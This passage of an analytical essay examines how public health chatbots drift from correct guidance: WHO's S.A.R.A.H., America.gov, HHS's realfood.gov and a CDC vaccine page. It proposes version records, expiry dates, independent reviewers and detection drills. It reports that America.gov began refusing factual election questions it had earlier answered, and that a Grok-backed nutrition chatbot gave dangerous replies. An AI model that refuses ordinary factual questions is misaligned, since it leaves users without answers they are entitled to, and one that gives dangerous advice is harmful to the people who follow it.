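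WHO called S.A.R.A.H. an early prototype and warned on its website that the answers "may not always be accurate". Alain Labrique, WHO's director of digital health, said such technologies couldn't replace a clinician. The approach has some merit, because WHO was open about the risk and asked researchers and governments how to improve the chatbot. Much of the chatbot's subject matter also changes slowly. For example, advice on quitting smoking from 2021 was probably still sound in 2024.

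A general warning doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt. A statement that the chatbot's information ended in September 2021 would have been more useful, because anyone asking about a new drug could have seen that the answer might be outdated. But users would still have needed to know that the facts had changed since then, so it is better for the operator to find the outdated subjects itself.

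The model's training data could predate many changes to WHO's guidance. In the UK Health Security Agency's tests, about 31% of the questions came from documents that the government had updated within a year. If WHO's guidance changed at that rate and the updates fell at random, about 60% of it would have changed at least once in the two and a half years between the end of the model's training data and the launch. Many updates are minor, so a much smaller share of answers would be wrong, but someone has to compare the changes with the chatbot's answers to find out which changes matter.

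Supporters of general models could fairly reply that WHO chose an old one. GPT-4 Turbo was available by then, and its more recent training data probably covered lecanemab. But every model's training ends at some date, and its information becomes more outdated until the operator replaces the model. In the meantime, the operator needs a list of important changes and a way to supply them to the model, such as a small library of recent guidance.

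An operator with a library of approved answers can also give each answer an expiry date. Advice on an outbreak may need to expire within days, while an explanation of how the lungs work can last for years. If 200 answers each expire after six months, experts have to renew about eight a week. If they renew only six, the chatbot loses about two answers a week, or about a quarter of its library in six months.

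S.A.R.A.H.'s privacy rules also made errors harder to find. Visits were anonymous, and users could choose whether to share their questions with WHO in a survey. People who volunteer for a survey may ask different questions from those who don't. WHO could have partly made up for this by having staff ask the chatbot about every new WHO report on the day it was published.

### America.gov's answers in its first two days

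America.gov appears to solve the problem of old information because it draws on current government sources. President Donald Trump launched it on 29 September 2026, and its chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's company. The site is advertised as offering "simple answers only from official government sources". *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the administration wants the site to become the main portal for federal services.

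The government's case is largely about convenience. According to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), Trump contrasted the site at its launch with a maze of tens of thousands of government websites and more than 10,000 forms. A single source of health information has other advantages. A parent doesn't have to work out which of several pages is genuine, and staff can correct a mistake in one place. Two people with the same question are also less likely to get conflicting advice, a problem that arose when CataractBot's library contained two expert-approved answers about washing hair after surgery.

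The day after the launch, the physician Céline Gounder published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026). She asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and reports that it got some right and some wrong. Because one doctor chose the questions, and chose disputed subjects, the results can't show how often the chatbot is wrong overall. But the wrong answers show that restricting a chatbot to official sources doesn't make every answer correct.

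The chatbot's answers could also change overnight. On the first day, it contradicted several of Trump's claims, telling users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, compares its replies to the same question on consecutive days. On 29 September, when asked about widespread voter fraud in 2020, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. On 30 September, it declined to discuss past elections, though it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

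The refusals weren't consistent either. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer her at about 9:15 on the second morning but still told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again.

Legum's newsletter called the change censorship, and Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that political guardrails could be shaping the answers. Chowdhury and David Nesting, a former federal technology official, also saw innocent explanations. The chatbot may answer a question that borders on what it treats as "too political" on one attempt and refuse it on the next. The two underlying models may treat the same question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Users got different responses on the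 same morning, which fits these explanations but would also fit a change of instructions that reached some users before others.

Testers could tell a real change from chance by repeating a question. If a chatbot refuses a borderline question 10% of the time, one refusal after one answer is little evidence of a change. But if a tester asks ten times the next day and gets five refusals, chance alone would produce five or more only about once in 600 such tests. On America.gov, attempts should be more than two hours apart so that the tester doesn't keep getting the same stored answer.

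Such a test could show that something had changed, but not who changed it or why. For that, people need a version record, which lists the models, instructions and sources in use by date and gives the reason for each change. The General Services Administration, the federal agency that Lotz asked about the guardrails, didn't immediately respond. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to give Americans accurate and reliable information. An operator may have good reasons not to publish every instruction, since some people would use them to get around the safeguards, but it could publish a summary and give the complete record to an independent auditor.

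What happened to the election answers could also happen to an answer about vaccines. A parent who asks on Tuesday and again on Wednesday might get a clear recommendation and then a refusal, without being told that the evidence hasn't changed. The stakes will rise in early 2027, when the government plans to let people use the site for tasks such as enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

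Another federal service had even less control over its answers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put an "Ask" box on its nutrition site, realfood.gov, which sent users' questions to Grok. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* describes dangerous replies, including the recommendations in its title. The questions were provocative, but a nutrition service should be able to decline them. A department that only passes questions to a company's chatbot can't set the chatbot's limits, test new versions in advance or withdraw individual bad answers, even though users ask their questions on a page with the department's name on it.

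### When the official page is wrong

Better software can't help if the official text is wrong. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its page on vaccines and autism. Larson (2025), a pharmacologist with research experience in vaccines, quotes the new text in a formal request for correction dated 23 November. The new text states that "vaccines do not cause autism" isn't an evidence-based claim, because studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

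The argument sets a standard that no study can meet. A study can show that any effect is smaller than a certain size, but it can't show that the effect is exactly zero. If 1,000 people eat a food and none of them falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. By the CDC page's reasoning, nobody could state that the food, or anything else, doesn't cause a disease. Studies have looked for a link between vaccines and autism and haven't found one, but readers of the new page could easily conclude that the question is open.

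A chatbot that answers from this page can be faithful to its source and still mislead parents. An LLM judge that compares answers with the CDC's text wouldn't detect the error, and could even give a lower score to an answer that says vaccines don't cause autism.

Expiry dates wouldn't help either, because they prompt staff to fetch the latest official text, which in this case was the problem. S.A.R.A.H. needed new information sooner, whereas a library that includes the CDC page needs someone to examine new information before it is added. An operator can meet both needs by having software compare each official page with a saved copy every day. Small changes, such as a new phone number, can be added after a quick look. If a recommendation or a statement about risk changes, an expert checks what new evidence supports it. For urgent changes, such as a drug recall, an expert has to be available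 the same day.

### One official source or several

Many doctors and health departments have stopped treating the CDC as a sufficient source. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, interviewed John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts who had relied on the agency for 30 years, reading its weekly outbreak reports, checking its travel advice and sending worried families to its website. Then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, replaced every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board. Some of the new members are prominent vaccine sceptics. Snyder now calls the agency "a completely unreputable source of information". Some paediatricians are writing their own material for families instead.

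States have also published their own advice. The California Department of Developmental Services told families in a letter that there is no scientific evidence that vaccines or Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, cause autism. The letter referred them to information from several West Coast states. A California family that consulted both the CDC and the state would find two official answers to the same question.

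Kennedy also wants people to rely less on a single authority, but for a different reason. On the day America.gov opened, he said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from "medical tyranny". That is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that uses only official sources. America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, and a patient who doubts what the CDC recommends won't get an independent second opinion from a chatbot that repeats it.

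The case for using several sources has weaknesses too. States and medical associations can also make mistakes or come under political pressure. Few can replace the CDC's national data on outbreaks, which doctors may still need even if they reject its vaccine pages. A state's name also might not reassure people. KFF (2026) found in July that trust in the CDC had held steady for six months after years of large declines, while trust in state government officials had fallen somewhat.

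The strongest reason for using several bodies is that they can catch one another's errors, but only if they consult different evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, ten of which come from a mistaken official page. Each reviewer catches 80% of the errors that their reference material can reveal, and one reviewer's misses don't depend on another's.

| Who reviews the answers | Errors that reach the public |
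|---|---|
| Two reviewers who both rely on the official page | 14 |
| Three reviewers who all rely on it | 11 |
| Two who rely on it and one who uses other evidence | 3 |

A third reviewer who relies on the same page removes about three errors, but none of the ten that come from the page. A reviewer who uses other evidence also catches eight of those ten. An operator that appoints a second reviewing body should therefore ask where that body gets its information. A medical association that copies the CDC's schedule, for example, adds little protection against a mistake in the schedule.

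Reviewing bodies will sometimes disagree, so the operator should decide in advance how to respond. It could withhold a passage as soon as two of its listed bodies contradict what the passage says, and have a panel of experts choose the replacement within a few days. Some disagreements are legitimate, because countries recommend different vaccine schedules to suit their own diseases and budgets. In those cases the chatbot should name the body whose advice applies where the person lives. It shouldn't present every dispute as evenly balanced, since a reader who sees one agency on each side may wrongly conclude that the evidence is evenly divided.

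### Reaching people who have already read the error

After an operator corrects an answer, people who read the wrong one may never hear of the correction. Suppose 200 people a day read a wrong answer for 30 days. If a tenth of those 6,000 people come back and see a notice, 5,400 will not have seen the correction. A service on WhatsApp could message all of them, but a website with anonymous visits could not. The privacy that protected S.A.R.A.H.'s users would also have prevented WHO from warning them. To protect privacy and still be able to send corrections, an operator could store a contact number with each answer for a few weeks and then delete it.

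Speed matters when correcting these errors. KFF's *Correcting False Health Claims and Navigating AI-Generated Information* (2026) reports that corrections can make people's beliefs more accurate, but may need to reach people before a claim has spread widely. It also cites research suggesting that people who read AI-generated search answers may be less likely to visit the original sources. Correcting only the source page could therefore miss many of the people the chatbot misled.

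An official name can help an error spread. According to KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026), research suggests that people are more willing to share a false claim when someone attributes it to an authoritative source. If a user posts a screenshot of a wrong answer from a government site, the operator cannot correct that copy. It can at least publish a dated list of its corrections, with the old and new wording, for journalists and doctors to cite.

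When the operator won't correct its own page, outsiders have few options. The Information Quality Act, a US law from 2000, requires federal agencies to let affected people seek corrections, and Larson sent a request to HHS, the department that oversees the CDC. Anyone with the patience to go through a page claim by claim, as Larson did, can use this route. But the department that receives the request is also responsible for the page, so a second reviewing body would be most useful here.

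### What the law requires of operators

US law deals with parts of this problem. In August, KFF's *Different State Regulatory Approaches Reflect Open Questions About AI Mental Health Tools* (2026) found that some states restrict AI from providing therapy or advertising itself as therapy. Others have passed or are considering rules on data protection, disclosure and patients' consent. In November, KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) described new regulations and guidelines on human oversight and accountability.

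| Kind of law | What it requires | Whether it would prevent a change like Tessa's |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI therapy | Keep chatbots from acting as therapists or advertising themselves as such | Only if the chatbot counts as therapy |
| Disclosure and consent | Tell people that they are using AI, or ask their permission | No: users could learn about the AI and still get the bad advice |
| Medical licensing | Don't practise medicine without a licence | Not directly: it may discourage personal advice |
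| Information Quality Act | Let affected people ask federal agencies for corrections | No: it covers federal agencies, not charities |
| Medical device law | Get major changes to the software reviewed first | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a medical device |

Medical device law comes closest to the change control that Tessa lacked. In the United States, a company that sells software to diagnose or treat a disease generally needs the Food and Drug Administration to review a major change, unless the agency has already accepted a plan for it. Software that only gives general health information usually falls outside this law. The operator of a public health chatbot can therefore change its model overnight without such a review, even if the chatbot reaches millions of people. Operators could adopt the same practice voluntarily by writing down which changes they may make freely and which need a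 new test.

Courts may add further duties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some doctors argue chatbots already break medical licensing laws, and that Pennsylvania is suing Character.ai over how its chatbot presents itself. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users. These are allegations, and both cases concern companies rather than health agencies. But they give every operator a reason to keep version records, because without them it may be unable to show what its chatbot told someone on a particular day.

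Lawsuits come after the harm, and they work poorly for the errors described here. A person who received outdated advice from S.A.R.A.H. might never learn that it was wrong. Someone who did learn would still have to show that the advice caused an injury, which is difficult if they had also read other websites and spoken to friends. A rule requiring operators to retest after each change would apply before anyone was harmed.

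Lawmakers considering such a rule would have little evidence of how well it works. Nobody appears to have compared health chatbots that have strict change control with similar ones that don't, or measured whether expiry dates and second reviewing bodies reduce wrong answers. The case for these controls rests on a few failures that they might have prevented. Failures that became news are a biased sample, because the public seldom hears about faulty changes that staff caught in time.

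An operator can start to fill the gap with a drill. On a private copy of the chatbot, one team secretly makes 20 changes, such as putting a wrong dose in a passage, leaving an expired answer in use, or switching to a new model without notice. The staff who normally monitor the service then run their usual checks. If they find 15 of the changes, their true detection rate could be between about 51% and 91%, so a single drill gives only a rough estimate. It would also show which kinds of change they missed and how many days they took to find the others.
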